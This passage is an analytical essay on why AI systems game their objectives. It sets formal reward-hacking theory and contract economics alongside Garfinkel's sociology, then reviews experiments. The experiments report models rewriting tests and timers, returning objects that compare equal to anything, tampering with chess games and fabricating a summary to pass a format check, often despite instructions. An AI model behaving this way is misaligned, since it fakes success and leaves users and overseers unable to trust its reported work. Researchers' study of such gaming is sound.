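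In chess, the surroundings include players and officials. Garfinkel's opponents would not let him swap matching pieces, although they could find no rule against it. The International Chess Federation concedes in the preface to its *Laws of Chess* that the laws cannot cover every situation. It relies on the arbiter's sound judgement and warns that too detailed a rule might take away the arbiter's freedom to exercise that judgement. A chess program needs no arbiter because its programmers have reduced the game to a set of permitted moves. It cannot swap two pieces or distract its opponent.

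When that reduction fails, we can see how much depends on it. Dharna and colleagues describe a case from a research version of the strategy game StarCraft II, in which programs had to win small battles. Winning is as clear an objective there as it is in chess, and the programs' rewards rose. But when the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the programs had learned to run out of the area where they controlled their troops, at which point the game's built-in computer player took over and fought competently for them. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in player could no longer take over. Their rule for winning had been clear, but they had assumed that whoever earned the reward would do the fighting.

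If a defender of the incompleteness claim can point to "surroundings" whenever a specification works, no success could ever count against the claim. The reply therefore has content only where the defender can say what the surroundings supply and what would go wrong without them, as is possible for the checker and the battles. The objector still has a point, because with a proof checker the unstated background matters only for the statement of the theorem, which is usually far shorter than the proof and which people can inspect closely. This makes the remaining judgement much easier, though the specification is still incomplete.

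### Why a gap is not yet an exploit

Incompleteness alone does not explain why the boat circled when most people would finish the race, or tell us which gaps a system will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied the second question in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with other language models judging its answers. Some of these judges accept a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:" as a correct solution.

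The model exploited such a flaw in only 12 of the 36 main training runs. To predict which flaw it would exploit first, the researchers multiplied how often the model produced each kind of bad answer before training by how often the judge accepted it. The flaw with the highest product came first in all 12 runs, whereas the one the judge accepted most often came first in only six. In four more runs, the researchers imitated a patch by rejecting one kind of bad answer outright, and they correctly predicted which flaw the model would exploit first in three of them.

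These were small models, and the researchers had deliberately taught the model to produce the bad answers occasionally. In the three main runs where they had not, it exploited no flaws. All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, and the model never exploited a flaw when the same judges assessed easy ones. Difficulty matters because the training method compares each answer with others to the same problem, so a worthless answer that the judge accepts stands out most when the honest attempts fail.

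## Does the mathematics of misspecified rewards already explain gaming?

Lyu, Zhao and Qin multiplied two frequencies to predict which flaw a model would exploit, and their calculation doesn't refer to shared expectations. More general theories of misspecified rewards don't either. They make Goodhart's law precise, which goes back to a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart on British monetary policy. In its popular wording, when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. This wording gives no mechanism or conditions, and it isn't always true, since a chess program that targets wins gets better at chess. The mathematical work is meant to establish when a proxy fails and what happens when it does. If it succeeds, there may be little left for Garfinkel's background expectancies to explain.

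### When a higher score can mean a worse result

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let P be a policy's expected return under the proxy reward, and T its expected return under the true reward, which represents what the designers want. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, a and b, for which P(b) is higher than P(a) but T(b) is lower than T(a). In CoastRunners, a could be finishing the course and b circling in the lagoon. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and a change of policy that raises the proxy return can never lower the true return.

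Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the robot scores more for cleaning just the attic (true value 1) than for cleaning the other two rooms (true value 2). But omissions can be harmless. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because the kitchen is worth no more than either rewarded room, so the robot can't raise its score by lowering the true value.

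A proxy can also fail when it leaves nothing out but gives things the wrong weights. Suppose the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, and the proxy gives 1 for each. The robot then scores 2 for the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, and only 1 for the kitchen, which is worth 3. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) reports that Pan and colleagues classify this kind of error as misweighting. A reading based on unstated expectations doesn't fit such errors, because the designer did state how much each room counts and got it wrong.

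Even the harmless omission becomes harmful if the robot can choose its actions at random. Suppose it switches from always cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning only the attic on a random half of its days. Its expected score under the proxy that omits the kitchen rises from 0 to 0.5, while the expected true value falls from 1 to 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the normal situation. Their theorem covers any set of policies that contains an "open set", which roughly means that the probabilities of a policy's actions can be nudged in every direction without leaving the set. On such a set, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same return or both rank all the policies in the same order. The proof relies on the fact that a policy's expected return is a sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, weighted by the rewards. If two rewards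 rank policies differently, some change in these frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other, and an open set leaves room to make that change. The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions. It still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

For finite sets of policies, by contrast, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, according to the second theorem. A robot that must either clean each room or leave it, for example, has only eight policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in this theorem, which also requires that the policies' action frequencies do not all lie on a single line.

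The 2026 paper also extends the argument from rewards to world models, which approximate how an environment responds to actions. A world model is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real environment ranks them the other way round. Exploitability is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, and the 2022 theorem follows as a special case. Restricting the policies to a finite set no longer guarantees a safe alternative, though the paper derives a planning horizon within which a relaxed version of safety holds. The extension matters here because programs that exploit errors in a simulator's physics fit Garfinkel's concepts badly, but the mathematics treats them in the same way as the boat.

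But Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. A proxy counts as hackable if a bad pair of policies exists, even if training never moves from one to the other. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and point out that it even includes pairs in which no one would expect the system to find the better policy, such as a robot solving climate change while learning to wash dishes.

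### Nine units of effort

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models people who value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but face trade-offs because resources are limited. A robot optimises a proxy that includes only some of these attributes. If the optimisation settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could score higher by taking a little from it and adding to an attribute the proxy includes, so the optimisation would not have settled.

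Suppose a help desk has nine units of effort to divide among one stated good, the number of complaints answered, and two unstated ones, accuracy and courtesy. The true value of its work is the sum of the square roots of the effort put into each good, so each extra unit put into a good adds less than the one before.

| Effort on the stated good | Effort on each unstated good | True value |
|---|---|---|
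| 1 | 4 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.20 |
| 5 | 2 | 5.06 |
| 7 | 1 | 4.65 |
| 9 | 0 | 3.00 |

The stated good rises at every step. The first step is a real improvement because the desk was answering too few complaints, so a manager looking at it on the first day would have been right to reward answering more. From the second step on, the same reward does damage.

Diminishing returns cause the damage. If every unit counted equally, the true value would be 9 in every row, and the loss of accuracy and courtesy would not matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore need further conditions to show that losing the unmentioned attributes is harmful. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall very low. Under these conditions, the true value eventually drops below any given level. At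 the help desk it stops at 3.00, because effort cannot fall below zero.

Whether the third row counts as a failure depends on the definition. The drop from 5.20 to 5.06 while the score rises is enough to make the proxy hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward. Under that definition, a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than a reference policy. If the first row is the reference, maximising the stated good lowers the desk's true return from 5.00 to 3.00.

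In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object that theorists too often measure performance against the best possible result, which does not distinguish disappointing results from harmful ones. They propose using as a baseline the value people would get if nobody deployed the system. If the help desk would have stayed at 5.00 without the system, the third row is still a small benefit and the fourth is a loss. They call performance catastrophic only when value falls a good part of the way from this baseline to the value of a world that bears no relation to human preferences.

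The single peak in the table fits a more general result. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that when one setting controls how hard a system optimises a proxy, under certain conditions the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, optimising even a proxy that carries very little information about what people want can improve on the starting point, if one limits the optimisation enough.

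Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest either holding fixed the attributes that the proxy omits or revising the proxy as circumstances change. A manager who revised the proxy would stop rewarding extra answers once the desk reached three units of each good. But she would have to notice that accuracy and courtesy now matter as much as speed, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that she can.

### Who fills the gaps in a contract?

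Economists studied incomplete objectives for human agents long before AI researchers took up the subject. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from the ideal of a complete contract, which would specify an agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts are incomplete. An agreement to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties don't mean it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

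Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list reasons why contracts have gaps and find counterparts in reward design. Drafters may not think of every circumstance, or may decide that working out and writing more terms costs too much. They may leave out terms that no court could verify, as reward designers leave out what they don't know how to measure. They may also leave a gap deliberately, expecting to renegotiate or to let a third party fill it when more is known. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

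Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied an economic version of the help desk's problem in 1991. They showed that when a job has a measurable part and an unmeasurable part, it can be best to weaken the incentive for the measurable part. For instance, a school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by test results, since payment by results draws effort away from teaching pupils to solve problems creatively. This is the mathematics of omitted attributes applied to people, which suggests that rewards can divert effort from what they omit in people as well as in machines.

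People nevertheless often do things that aren't in their contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example in which a robot is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase later appears in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A human worker paid only for carrying boxes walks around it. They attribute this to implied terms in her contract. If she breaks the vase, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or her reputation, or feel guilty. Courts supply some of these terms and informal norms supply others, and both parties know this when they sign.

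This is close to Garfinkel's view. The vase is a good example of a background expectancy, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also doubt that anyone could build the missing norms into a machine one by one, which they regard as no more possible than writing a complete contract. Breaking the vase may be right if the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, but it may be wrong again if the vase is sacred to the patients.

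The accounts differ on why the worker avoids the vase. In the contracting account, breaking it would reduce her reward, if that reward includes guilt and reputation. For Garfinkel, people follow a basic rule whatever the consequences for themselves. An economist can model this as a very large penalty for breaking the rule. But almost any behaviour can be modelled this way, and the penalty doesn't explain why Garfinkel's ticktacktoe players were bewildered as well as annoyed.

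*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) tries to explain mathematically why people enforce norms that seem pointless. It describes many norms as "largely invisible, taken for granted", citing Alfred Schutz, on whom Garfinkel also drew. A "silly rule" is one that brings nobody a direct material benefit when people follow it. Among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, ethnographers counted 402 arrows carried on nine hunting trips, of which the men used nine. The one man who made his arrows too long and decorated them with bright feathers was mocked.

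In their model, members decide whether to stay in a group by watching whether others punish violations. Silly rules give them more occasions to watch. In simulations with groups of 100, those with many silly rules were more likely to survive a false alarm about enforcement, if the rules were easy enough to follow. They also broke up sooner when enforcement had really collapsed. This offers a reason for something Garfinkel demonstrated but did not explain in this way, since a rule against swapping matching chess pieces would be silly in this sense.

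The model starts from a fixed set of rules that everyone knows, and each action either violates a rule or does not. Garfinkel's opponents had no rule to point to but still decided the swap was wrong. A mathematical model can therefore include society, but this one begins after people have settled what counts as a violation, which is the part Garfinkel studied.

### Why do some goods go unstated?

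The accounts differ in what they explain and what they assume:

| Question | Theorems on proxies | Incomplete contracting | Garfinkel |
|---|---|---|---|
| How can a higher score do harm? | Proxy and true reward rank policies differently; effort drains from what the proxy omits | Incentives draw effort towards the measurable part of a job | No mechanism |
| Why do goods go unstated? | Assumed | Limited foresight, drafting costs, things nobody can verify | People rely on one another to supply them, and no list would be complete |
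| Why do most people not exploit the gap? | Outside the theory | Implied terms, backed by courts, reputation and guilt | They hold one another to expectations as a condition of taking part |
| Do simulator errors fit? | Yes | Yes, as unforeseen circumstances | Poorly |

The mathematics does clearly better on the first row, because nothing in Garfinkel's work lets us predict that courtesy at the help desk will fall to zero, or that the trouble will start only after an initial improvement.

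The theorems, however, take the true reward as given and represent it as a ranking of policies or outcomes. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) object that such rankings contain no information about where a preference comes from, what justifies it or what it means socially. Someone who puts career before relationships has the same ranking whether the reason is ambition or pressure from others. The theorems are still valid, since they need only the ranking, but the missing information means we can't use them to predict which goods a designer will leave out.

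Many omissions have ordinary explanations that don't involve unstated social expectations. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a content recommendation service that aims for advertising revenue, high-quality engagement, diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure but well-being is extremely hard, so the designers leave well-being out even though they know it matters. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) offers a similar account for language models, the "Proxy Compression Hypothesis". An evaluator has to compress many qualities of an answer into one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may receive the same score. The survey attributes this to limited model capacity, checks that only pass or fail an answer, and restricted context (the amount of text a model can take into account at once).

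The vase is harder to explain in this way. Anyone could foresee that a robot carrying boxes might bump into something, and "don't break things" takes almost no effort to write. On Garfinkel's account, people leave out what a competent listener would find it strange to be told. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield can explain the omission too, since a drafter who knows that norms will supply a term saves effort by not writing it. Both explanations depend on the fact that people normally fill the gap for one another, because the effort of drafting and lack of foresight are not enough to predict the omission by themselves.

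A sharper disagreement is over whether a person with enough time could write out her own preferences. Marklund and colleagues assume, in their paper on catastrophic performance, that she could in principle do so as a computer program. Garfinkel's argument about instructions implies that she could not, because each clause would need further judgement to apply.

Marklund and colleagues' theorem on consequentialist objectives, which judge only outcomes, shows that this may matter little in practice. It gives the minimum number of bits of information about people's preferences that a proxy must contain for a very capable system to optimise it safely. This minimum is a quantity that grows roughly with the number of bits needed to identify a single safe outcome, divided by the chance that a capable system could achieve whichever outcome is easiest to bring about. If that chance is one in a million,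 the designer needs about a million times as much information, because the proxy has to cover alternatives for when the preferred outcomes prove impossible. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for a coding agent, one outcome might take terabytes to describe, and the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

A designer is no better off with a list of that length than with an endless one. Gaming would persist in either case, so we don't need Garfinkel's stronger claim to explain why patches keep falling short.

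The theorem's main assumption is that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about any other. People can infer one value from another, so a mover who knows not to break the vase needs no separate instruction about the lamp. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes in the same known group have the same value. They argue that the information needed could still be enormous. But the groups are given in advance, whereas the clinic's coders had to judge, folder by folder, whether a case was similar enough to count. Garfinkel studied how people make that judgement, and his work may help explain why short instructions are usually enough between people.

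If designers left instructions out only because of drafting effort and poor foresight, they would mostly omit what is rare, complicated or hard to measure. If Garfinkel is right, they would also omit simple, foreseeable things that would sound odd if said to a colleague. One could test this by giving people the tasks behind known cases of gaming and asking whether they would have needed each missing instruction. If they often answered "obviously not", that would support Garfinkel, though it would fit the contracting account's implied terms equally well.

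Marklund and colleagues derive their minimum for a system that knows its environment very well, but none of these theorems depends on whether the system understands the purpose of its task. Hackability is a relation between two rewards and a set of policies, so the CoastRunners score would be just as hackable for a program that could explain what a race is for. We therefore can't predict from the mathematics whether such a program would finish the course.

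## Do systems game because they lack the background, or although they have it?

The program in CoastRunners had no expectation about finishing a race, so it fits the missing-background claim but can't test it. A test needs systems that have the background and optimise a score. Language models come close, because they first learn from a vast amount of human writing, much of it about what people want when they ask for something, and developers then train many of them by reinforcement learning.

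*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes language models in gridworlds, small maps of squares built earlier to test simpler agents. The agent receives a visible score, while the experimenters keep a separate, hidden measure of safety. Training on the visible score reliably raised it, but hidden performance did not improve and sometimes fell. The researchers attribute this to optimising a proxy with a capable model, rather than to a particular training choice. The experiment is a weak test of the claim that systems game because they lack the background, since little of what a model has read about human purposes applies to an agent on a grid. Better tests use tasks whose purpose the model can state.

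### "No", ten times out of ten

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) that OpenAI's model o3 gamed the scoring in about 30 percent of runs on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems such as making a program run faster. On HCAST, a broader collection of software tasks, it did so in under 1 percent. One of o3's tricks, which Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) mention in *ImpossibleBench*, was to replace the function the scorer used to measure time. METR suggested that the rates might differ because o3 could read the scoring code in RE-Bench. Missing background does not easily explain the difference, since o3 presumably knew the purpose of a programming task equally well in both sets.

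METR also asked o3 ten times whether its conduct in one of these runs matched what the user had intended, and it answered no every time. On the task where METR told o3 beforehand to solve the problem in the intended way, the instruction made little difference, and o3 still cheated in most runs. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, a smaller test that adapts scenarios from METR and from a chess experiment, found similar behavior. Of the five models tested, o3 gamed by far the most, often despite instructions not to.

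In the original chess experiment, reported in *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told models to win against a strong chess program. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often tried to win by illegitimate means without being prompted to. These included OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. All four models could have explained that you don't win at chess by tampering with the game. The basic rules of chess are unusually clear, so ignorance of them probably doesn't explain the difference between the models. However, the experiment covers only one artificial setting, and a model might take an order to beat an unbeatable opponent as a puzzle about computers rather than a game of chess.

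### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong and colleagues built tasks in which gaming is easier to identify. They took existing programming problems and altered the tests to contradict the written description. If the correct answer for some input is 2, an altered test might accept only 3. In another version, they kept the correct test and added one that conflicts with it. The instructions give priority to the description, so a program can pass every test only by departing from it, and the researchers count every such pass as cheating. Some problems came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short exercises, and others from SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real projects with many files. With strict instructions and one altered test, GPT-5 cheated on 2.9 percent of the short exercises and 76 percent of the repairs.

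The instructions also told the models not to modify the tests. When Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated on the repairs with conflicting tests, they modified the tests more than 79 percent of the time. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. They sometimes left the tests alone and returned an object that compares as equal to anything, or had the program count its calls and change its answer accordingly. These solutions game the ban on modifying the tests, because they obey it but defeat its purpose.

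The researchers tried four versions of the instructions on the short exercises with conflicting tests. The loosest told the model to follow the description and pass all tests, and the next left out the request to pass them. The strictest told the model to look for tests that conflicted with the description, to stop and explain if it found any, and not to adapt the code to pass them. GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85 percent of the time under both of the two loosest versions. Wording mattered much less for the repairs, but there the researchers also tried an exit, a phrase the model could submit to ask for human intervention and end the run.

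| Model and tasks | Looser wording | Strict wording | With an exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, short exercises | 92% | 1% | not given |
| o3, short exercises | over 85% | 33% | not given |
| GPT-5, repairs | 66% | 54% | 9% |
| o3, repairs | not given | 49% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, repairs | 55% | 50% | a much smaller fall |

The strict wording already included an instruction to stop and explain. But the set-up ran for a fixed number of turns and reported the failed tests after each submission, so a model that stopped and explained would only have received another failure notice. The exit gave the models a way to report the problem to somebody, without adding any knowledge about programming or what tests are for. With it, GPT-5's cheating on the repairs fell from 54 to 9 percent. This is what we would expect if missing accountability were responsible, at least for OpenAI's models. Claude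 Opus 4.1 used the exit much less.

Another possible explanation for the fall from 92 to 1 percent on the short exercises is that the strict wording is a more complete specification. It tells the model what to do when the description and the tests disagree. The looser wording doesn't, and a working programmer might assume that the description is out of date. This explanation seems right for a model that returns the number needed to pass the test. It's harder to believe for a model that writes an object equal to everything, because no reading of the description calls for one.

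*Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them* raises a different objection, that contradictory tasks reveal only whether models exploit bad specifications. In its own tests, models had to make code run faster. The problems were realistic and difficult but solvable, and models exploited the evaluation there too.

### One gold ring

Programming tests leave room for doubt about what the user wanted. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) give a clearer case in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*. They told a model to keep as many of its gold rings as possible but also to comply with the user, who then asked for "some gold rings". A person who says this almost certainly wants more than one, so handing over a single ring would satisfy the narrowest reading of the request but defeat its purpose.

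In a separate multiple-choice question, the researchers asked whether the user wanted one object or more than one. Eleven of the fourteen models answered correctly every time, and the other three were all small. Llama-3.1-70B, one of the eleven, still gave a single object in 318 of 480 trials, and Gemini 2.0 Flash also exploited the loophole. Other models with perfect scores, including most of the Qwen models, generally gave more than one. Models that correctly identified what the user meant therefore differed in whether they exploited the loophole.

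The models had instructions to keep the rings, which makes this a milder case than o3's. An employee under such orders might also hand over one ring and blame the boss. But people adjust such behaviour to the circumstances, and the models hardly did. Llama gave away one object whether it had ten or ten thousand, and whether the objects were cheap or expensive. Choi and colleagues also tested the models on 36 stories from earlier research with people, in which the request comes from a boss, an equal or a subordinate. People's use of loopholes depends on who is asking, partly because a boss can make trouble for them, but the models showed no consistent effect of who asked. If people show restraint because they have to answer to someone, this result suggests that the models lacked that restraint, though single questions with no feedback gave them little reason to fear consequences.

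Choi and colleagues also tested ambiguous rules of the form "A and B or C", whose meaning depends on how the terms are grouped. In a card game, the larger models understood that an opponent would want them to score fewer points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most inclined to choose whichever grouping gave it more points. In a tax law version of the test, several models unexpectedly said the government would prefer the client to pay less. Some of them reasoned that high taxes reduce economic activity and therefore revenue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the expected answer only 38 percent of the time, and the largest Qwen model 4 percent. When these models then chose the lower tax, they may have thought they were doing what everyone wanted. This gives the missing-background claim some support, since their understanding of the request differed from the one the researchers took for granted.

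### The same knowledge with more training

A more direct test would hold a model's knowledge roughly constant and change something else. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) comes close to this by comparing four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first further reinforcement learning, largely on mathematics and programming problems. The second model gamed more often than the first in every pair, by between 32 and 170 percent. Practice at mathematics is unlikely to erase a model's knowledge of what people want from a summary or a sales record, so a loss of background probably doesn't explain the increase. The increase was also far larger in the programming settings (301 percent on average) than in the others (43 percent), as one would expect if training had rewarded exploits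 in code.

Greater skill accounts for some of the difference in gaming, since the models without the extra training sometimes got stuck in the more complicated settings before they could game anything. The researchers also could not tell how much of the gaming came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much came from the general style of reasoning that such training produces.

In one of their eight settings, an office task, the model has to summarise several articles, one of which is missing. The user says that a program will check the answers, but the program checks only their format. Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed that the file was empty, read the checking program and made up a summary in the right format. In another setting, a customer service model is instructed to share a link where customers can rate it. The researchers count it as gaming if the model leaves out the link more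 often with an angry customer than with a friendly one. This case is less clear-cut, because many tactful employees would hesitate to ask a furious customer for a rating. A model could depart from its instructions here because it has absorbed human background expectancies. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tasks may be ambiguous, but reply that at least one model had a low rate of gaming in most settings.

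They also told the models not to use the particular exploit in question. This lowered the rate for every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate was already low. In the sales setting, where a model can reach its quota by recording invalid sales, gaming almost vanished, but in the programming settings it fell only slightly. A designer has to know an exploit in order to forbid it, so the researchers expect such instructions to do less in practice. (Instructions during training can work differently. In *inoculation prompting*, developers tell the model then that exploits are allowed.)

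Rates in more recent tests vary widely between models. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests models that use tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never exploited a task, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so 13.9 percent of the time. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a model that had only learned to predict text, without first training it on examples of good answers. R1-Zero had learned from as much human writing as DeepSeek's other models of that generation, so its high rate fits the idea that later training matters more than background, although one model can't establish this.

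*Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is the safety report published with a model), reports how often models gamed impossible coding problems. Mythos Preview gamed 37.5 percent of them, or 20 percent when the prompt discouraged gaming. The older Claude Opus 4.6 gamed 45 percent, or 37.5 percent with the discouraging prompt. On impossible tasks that required operating a computer through its screen, the discouraging prompt lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3 to 3.8 percent, but Opus 4.6 gamed more with that prompt (31.6 percent) than without it (24 percent). The digest also mentions a habit of "rationalizing around explicit constraints on narrow semantic grounds". A model needs a good command of language to do this, and probably some idea of what the constraint was for.

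Newer models don't always game less. Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, ran coding benchmarks in their standard form and in a stricter one. Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest setting, solved 91 percent of the problems in one benchmark under standard conditions and 82 percent under strict ones. Cursor found that such gaps were far larger in newer models than in older ones, although GPT models did not show the same rise. Cursor's own model had the largest gap on another benchmark, which at least suggests that the company did not design the test to flatter itself. Part of that model's standard score came from access to known fixes. Models that look up fixes may be applying expectations from ordinary programming to what the benchmark's designers meant as an examination.

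OpenAI offers an explanation that supports the missing-background claim. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* described a new test of whether a model will act beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so in 48 percent of cases, and Astra in none. The company credits Astra with "substantial improvements in understanding user intent". But the test measures behaviour, and training that penalised going out of bounds could equally have produced the improvement. A commentator in *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* doubts that all of Astra's apparent improvement is good news, and notes that its reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's.

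### Is a statement about intent only trained talk?

Much of this evidence depends on models saying what a user wanted. A sceptic can reply that models have merely been trained to make such statements. Developers reward models for answers that people approve of, and a model asked whether its conduct matched the user's intention can take the question as a hint that it did not. On this view, o3 never had the background and had only learned what to say about it. Choi and colleagues take no position on whether language models really represent anyone's intentions, and they warn that a model's written reasoning may not be what led to its answer.

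The objection is strong against o3's ten answers, because o3 gave them after the task and they played no part in it. It has less force where a model needs the knowledge in order to act as it did. To choose the reading of an ambiguous card-game rule with the higher payoff, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to work out both readings and the payoff of each. When an unambiguous rule went against it, it followed the rule in 93 percent of cases, so it wasn't simply picking the higher payoff. GPT-5's use of the exit is weaker evidence. The exit reduced performance on the original, solvable problems relatively little, which suggests that GPT-5 could tell a broken task from a hard one. But a model that asked for help after any failed test might produce much the same figures, since it would pass most solvable problems anyway.

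The claim that systems game because they lack the background is worth testing only if "background" means knowledge that a system could have and still fail to act on. The sceptic about o3 says instead that having an expectation means acting on it, not just being able to state it. Garfinkel would have some sympathy with that, since people act on the expectancies he describes without stating them. But if a system has an expectation only when it complies, "it gamed because it lacked the expectation" means little more than "it gamed because it did not comply", which doesn't explain the gaming. If having the background means knowing it, Llama had what it needed to know about the rings, and o3 very probably knew what its users wanted.

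The models that can state an expectation and break it therefore count against the missing-background claim. They fit the accountability claim better but don't prove it, because they fit equally well with an engineer's explanation that training rewarded passing the tests and the models learned to pass them. One could also describe this as nobody objecting during training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) shows what can happen when nobody objects during use. Models played repeated text games with a deliberate loophole. The three models examined most closely often needed several games to find it, but a model that had used it once almost certainly used it again. A model that exploited the loophole won without having to give the explanation that many of Garfinkel's ticktacktoe players demanded.

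### Norms that no training text contains

Language models' training data covers rings, chess and programming, so we can't easily use these models to test what happens when the background is missing. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) remove it on purpose by inventing 48 arbitrary norms for a group of language models, such as making every message longer than 400 words or writing "brimble" for "because". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' "silly rules" inspired the norms. No model could have learned from its training data that this group enforces these norms.

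Two models that know the norm discuss difficult exam questions with a newcomer that does not. If the newcomer's message follows the norm, the two models share their answers and reasoning. If it doesn't, they reply only "No response." The newcomer has an incentive to follow the norm, because its answers improve when the others help. In some rounds it only watches the other two talk.

A newcomer that had only a record of its last ten debates failed to learn the norms. Its accuracy on the exam questions stayed below 30 percent, lower than when the others shared their reasoning unconditionally. Even the much stronger Claude Sonnet mostly failed to follow the norms with memory alone. The researchers then added a "normative module", in which a language model studies the group's messages and edits the newcomer's message to fit. The simplest module imitates the examples directly. Others first write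 down a guess at the rule, compare accepted messages with refused ones, or keep notes on what each member seems to expect. All of these modules helped considerably, although success still varied a great deal with the type of norm and the model.

The newcomer could have made all the modules' inquiries from its own record. It had therefore lacked, among other things, a prompt to look for any norm, which Garfinkel's ticktacktoe players did not need.

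To test whether the modules had identified the norm, Wynn and colleagues gave individual members personal habits that nobody enforced, such as using a triangle symbol or repeatedly inserting a nonsense word. The newcomer copied these habits along with the norm. In one case the norm required a single symbol, but the module's written rule also required a triangle, the word "side" and the nonsense word "velmish". The better a system followed the real norm, the more habits it tended to copy. Modules that attended to refusals copied somewhat fewer.

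Children also copy pointless actions, often because they think that is how things are done. But Wynn and colleagues note from developmental research that children do this less when copying puts them at a disadvantage. So the researchers limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the other members long-winded habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. The newcomer and its module were both told about the limit. Most systems kept writing the sonnets. With Gemma 4 31B, which had been the best model for the module, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half.

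These results come from one set of exam questions and a small newcomer model, Gemma-3 4B. A larger newcomer might do better, but larger models made the same mistake when the researchers put them in the module. The newcomer in *Reading the Room* collected what the members had in common, and what they didn't, without working out which parts they held one another to. This recalls Garfinkel's remark that common understanding is an operation and not an overlap between sets. Li, Min and colleagues (2026) measure the overlap in *TUX*. They had 241 people and 200 language-model agents with assigned personalities place items on scales, such as bungee jumping on a scale from stressful to thrilling. People agreed more with agents of similar personality than with random ones, but the effect was small. Nobody in that task had to infer an expectation from someone else's reaction, whereas the newcomer in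 *Reading the Room* had to.

The missing-background claim is most plausible in this experiment. The newcomer broke the norms because it didn't know them, and it did better when a module supplied a rough version of them. But it gained nothing by breaking them, so it wasn't gaming anything. The experiment therefore supports a claim about how systems fail to comply with norms, and it supports a claim about why they exploit scores only by analogy.

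The experiment also bears on accountability, because the group held the newcomer to its norms and penalised every breach. That wasn't enough, because the accountability claim concerns expectations that a system can recognise, and the newcomer's penalty was a refusal that gave no hint of what was wrong. Some of Garfinkel's subjects did say what they objected to, even when they were angry. Wynn and colleagues chose unexplained refusals because real groups often punish outsiders that way. A person joining such a group might well struggle too, but could also ask a member what was wrong.

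## Does it matter whether a system takes an exploit to be cheating?

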